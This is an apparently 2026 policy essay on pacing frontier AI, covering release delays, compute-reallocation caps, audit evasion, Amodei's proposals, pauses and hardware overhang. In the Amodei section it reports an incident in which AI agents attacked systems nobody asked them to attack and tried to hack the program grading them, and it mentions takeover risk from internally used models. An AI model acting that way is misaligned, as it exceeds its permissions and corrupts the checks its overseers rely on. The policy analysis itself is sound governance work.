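Delay also has drawbacks. Outsiders understand less about what AI can do, fewer people have access to frontier capabilities, and independent safety researchers have to study weaker models. A company can give early access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but according to the post, this would probably miss most of the benefits of a full release.

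Wide use of small models doesn't close the gap between companies' internal models and public ones. If a company's internal models keep improving at the recent pace of METR's time horizons and it waits four months to release them, its best internal model can handle tasks about twice as long as the best released model can. If outsiders then need nine more months to make a small version, its users are 13 months behind, and their model handles tasks about one twelfth as long as the company's best internal model can. These users could have plenty of practice with AI and still be badly surprised by the next release.

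### When a delay may still be worth it

The post grants that public release raises the risk of misuse, but its author thought the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos was low and would have released it soon after training. For later models, the post concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful in the longer run.

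It also considers keeping the gap large on purpose, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This would lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. But it would be expensive and need a lot of discipline. If a much better model did become public, society would also be less prepared than if it had seen each step.

The other objection is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research, by having it do the work or by distilling it. This brings much stronger systems closer and helps rivals catch up with the leader. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, though its author guesses that the benefits are larger. A company could reduce the problem by blocking the use of its models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

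Distillation has both benefits and drawbacks for early deployment, because a company that withholds its best model also delays some of the small models that would be distilled from it.

One reader suspected that models used inside companies pose a much greater risk of takeover than released ones. If so, release dates matter less than the post assumes, and slowing internal use matters even more. The cycle is also less worrying while people still direct the research, since frontier models remain weak at choosing what to investigate. On this evidence, delaying a release by a few weeks to warn software makers about security flaws seems reasonable, but a policy of always releasing late is harder to defend.

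Rules that apply only at release can widen the gap by accident. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. Legal liability for harm could have a similar effect, because a company that keeps a model to itself is less likely to harm a customer. The post suggests, with little confidence, that such rules may do more harm than good, but acknowledges that delaying releases could be a first step towards delaying internal use.

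### Moving chips from research to customers

A company can slow frontier research without taking AI away from anyone. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses, mainly serving customers. Their example has these rounded figures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
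| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get 2.7 times as much compute as before, and small models could use it for many more tasks. This is close to what advocates of early deployment want and, unlike wide deployment alone, it takes chips away from research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they argue that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

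Gan's model offers a rough check on this figure. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves research with 23% of the compute it would have had. With speed tied to the square root of research compute, research slows by a factor of √(64/15), or about 2.07. Growth in the company's total compute still doubles that speed every year. If the stronger system would have arrived after D years without the cap, it arrives after D′ years with it, where

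2^D′ − 1 = 2.07 × (2^D − 1)

A system that was one year away arrives about seven months late, and one that was two years away arrives about ten months late. The delay never exceeds 13 months, because by then the company's compute has grown so much that 15% of it equals 64% of what it had before. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, though near the top of the range this simple model allows. If the extra customers pay for more chips than the company would otherwise have bought, the delay is shorter.

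A percentage cap also gets looser every month in absolute terms. To hold research at its reduced level, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

### Can the company switch the chips back?

The proposal relies on disclosure to catch companies that do. Each company would log the jobs on its chips, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify the report. Any job that improves capabilities would count against the cap, even if it also helped safety. In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies report every two weeks and publish the reports where false statements carry real penalties, such as in financial disclosures.

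They concede that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21% for research. In Gan's model, its research would run at 57% of the original speed instead of 48%, so most of the slowdown would remain.

If a company openly switched chips from serving customers back to research, an audit would probably reveal it within weeks but wouldn't prevent it. In Larsen and Dean's example, returning to the old division of chips would multiply research compute by 3.4 and research speed by about 1.8. The risk of angering customers might discourage a company from switching, but one close to a much stronger system could decide that the gain was worth losing them. Preventing an open switch takes a law or a binding agreement.

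Disclosure would still be useful for other ways of slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit short of turning off the chips needs disclosure, since a company could break almost any compute rule if nobody monitored compliance. Leicht is more doubtful and thinks compute limits look fairly easy to game.

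One alternative is a deployment lag, which lets a company use only models that have reached a certain age for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a compute cap is about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag brings longer-term benefits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this helpful but weaker than other proposals because developers could game it. For example, they say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might look weaker than it was.

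### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet.

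Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Amodei didn't want to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

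Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of Christiano's model, a day of delay is now more valuable because researchers can do more with it. Amodei's comparison also suggests that small models can teach people only so much. A hospital can learn to manage its own procedures with one, but a safety researcher who wants to study deception probably needs a stronger model.

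In November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include required risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

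A waiting period could also narrow the internal-public gap if the company released the model during it. People outside the company would then use the model before it helped build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this order for models that can automate most or all AI research.

Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Amodei's statement in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and compute for later stages of training. Another replied that if Anthropic were misleading the public so openly, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

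### How much time would this buy?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but thought it didn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day period maintained throughout takeoff would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

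The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the kind of work a company stops matters much more than the length of the pause.

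A delay of a few months could still help some small models fill their niches. If a company would otherwise finish adopting one just as the stronger system arrived, five extra months would let it use the model through a busy season and correct some mistakes, and a full year would help more. Neither delay would be enough for an organisation that needed a decade to reorganise.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would want the United States to resume development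 as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### China and the lead

A slowdown in the United States alone would also slow Chinese developers to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Small models might improve more slowly for the same reason, although those already in use would keep working.

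*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute is becoming more valuable as AI takes over more research and other work. Parrack therefore thinks the United States has room to slow down, though its advantage would be weaker if China pooled its chips or export controls failed.

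The same advantage makes the hardware overhang worse, because a country that slows its research while keeping nine times as many chips as its rival could run very many copies of a stronger system. Parrack treats this reserve as insurance, but for premise 2 it is part of the problem.

### Whether slowing suits the leading companies

Thompson believes concern about safety motivates the calls to slow down, but adds that a slowdown would also help the leading companies commercially. Models have improved so quickly that several overhangs have formed, and some of them cause problems for the models' developers. Slower improvement would give these companies time to reduce them.

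For instance, a developer might release a model that can manage a customer's accounts before building a good product for accountants. If the next model comes out four months later, the developer has to start adapting the product again, and a rival may finish adapting its own first. With a year between models, the developer could sell the first model to many more accountants. This example is invented, but it shows how a slowdown could both reduce a capability overhang and raise profits.

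Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to competitors, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doesn't think spreading these practices is worth the acceleration, because he considers even the best current ones woefully inadequate.

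A policy can be right even if a company profits from it, and here the profit could make the policy easier to adopt. The profit is also a reason to have outsiders set the limits, because a leading company may prefer rules that preserve its lead, or a slowdown that ends when its new products are ready.

### Stopping frontier training

A complete stop to frontier development would leave existing models running, so hospitals and offices could keep using them. Developers could also keep making cheaper versions of the best existing models, unless the stop covered small models too. Early deployment would have its best chance of filling niches and putting unused abilities to work under these conditions.

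The usual objection is that a pause creates an overhang of its own. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models, and progress is extremely fast until AI is back on its old trend.

Gan's scenario illustrates how serious this might be. Suppose a stronger system is one year of research away, so that it arrives in month 12 if there is no pause. If training and research stop for a year while chips keep accumulating, research resumes at twice its old speed.

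| Policy | Arrival of the stronger system | Months of active research |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 12 | 12 |
| One-year pause, chip supply keeps growing | Month 19 | 7 |
| One-year pause, chip supply frozen | Month 24 | 12 |

The pause adds 12 quiet months but removes five active ones, in which people could have studied increasingly strong systems and adapted to them. The pause is worse than no pause only if an active month is worth more than about 2.4 quiet ones. That ratio is within the range Christiano considered for the value of later time, so the objection could be right in this case.

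The objection is stronger if research on methods continues during the pause. If that research made every chip four times as effective, the stronger system would arrive about four months after training resumed. A pause would then be the worse choice if an active month were worth more than about 1.5 quiet ones. OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining may be a small example of this, if gw is right about its cause.

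### Limiting chips as well

In the example, freezing the chip supply removes the jump from extra hardware. *We're not ready* includes a chip freeze in its ideal pause, along with a halt to major improvements in algorithms.

Chips are easier to control than algorithms because so few companies can make them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain. Advanced AI chips are also specialised and expensive. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs a data centre's power and cooling, so governments could track such chips without interfering much with ordinary computers.

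*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for the construction of new chip factories, inspecting existing ones and restricting the machines and materials they need. These measures would have to cover every major producer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* agrees that the supply chain gives governments a lot of leverage, but considers international restraint much harder than domestic regulation.

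Freezing chip production would keep the stock of chips from growing, but the existing chips would still be available to the next system unless governments also shut down or dismantled some of them.

### The burden of proof

A pause gives people more time, but an overhang can offset some of that gain by making progress faster afterwards. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calls this offset a second-order effect. It can be larger than the gain, but the post says people should doubt that it is until they have looked at the details. The overhang objection also depends on progress after a pause being so fast that alignment research would be further behind at a given level of AI capability than it would have been without the pause. The post argues that this isn't obvious.

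This is a sensible starting point, but in the example above, the answer depends on how fast the chip supply grows, what work people do during the pause and how useful it is to study stronger systems. A critic who cites an overhang needs to estimate these to have a real objection.

The historical evidence is thin but doesn't favour the critics. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that technologies rarely leap ahead after a period of restraint. Land speed records are a partial, short-lived example, from a field that never attracted much effort. The United States Navy may have had something similar between the world wars, but no other great power's navy did. None of these cases involved a product as easy to copy as software, so they provide little evidence of how fast AI would recover.

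AI companies might also find it hard to catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that better AI attracts talented researchers and generates useful data, including data on how people use chatbots. A pause would interrupt both, so progress afterwards would be slower than you would expect from the number of chips alone.

### Leicht's case against a pause

Leicht objects to a pause for reasons beyond the overhang. Leicht supports preparing ways to slow AI, but says it would be a "blunder" to halt it and resume later in a worse position. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to an earlier essay, Leicht thinks the present position is fairly good because there is little compute overhang, several developers compete, and democracies control the chip supply chain. In Leicht's view, a pause would put all this at risk.

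The claim about compute is right for idle chips, which were scarce in 2026, but wrong for chips that owners could take from other work. The reply also argues that the point of a pause is to use the time to improve the situation, and that taking humans out of AI research would probably speed up progress much more than any spare compute would.

Leicht answered that a pause could ruin the companies and investors behind today's AI. Others would know that powerful AI was possible and would look for another way to build it, perhaps in secret. Governments might lead the next attempt, using methods that needed fewer chips and were harder to monitor. Leicht also fears that politics would produce a badly designed pause that covered only the United States and let companies use strong models internally.

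Some of this weakens the hardware objection. If investors withdrew, companies would order fewer chips and put some existing ones to other uses, so fewer would be available when the pause ended. The main danger would then come from unused ideas and unknown developers. A proposed American moratorium on new data centres, which Leicht criticises, would also limit hardware directly.

A collapse would be bad for organisations that rent small models, since their supplier might go out of business, but open-weight models on an organisation's own computers would keep working. So under this policy, the models most likely to survive long enough for people to learn from them are also the hardest to withdraw after misuse.

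A pause could end in stages. *We're not ready* proposes allowing some further progress once it is clear how to make it with negligible catastrophic risk, then pausing again before the next dangerous step. Developers would use the stored chips a few at a time, and organisations could adjust between steps. Someone would still have to verify how many chips went into each step, much as auditors would under Larsen and Dean's cap.
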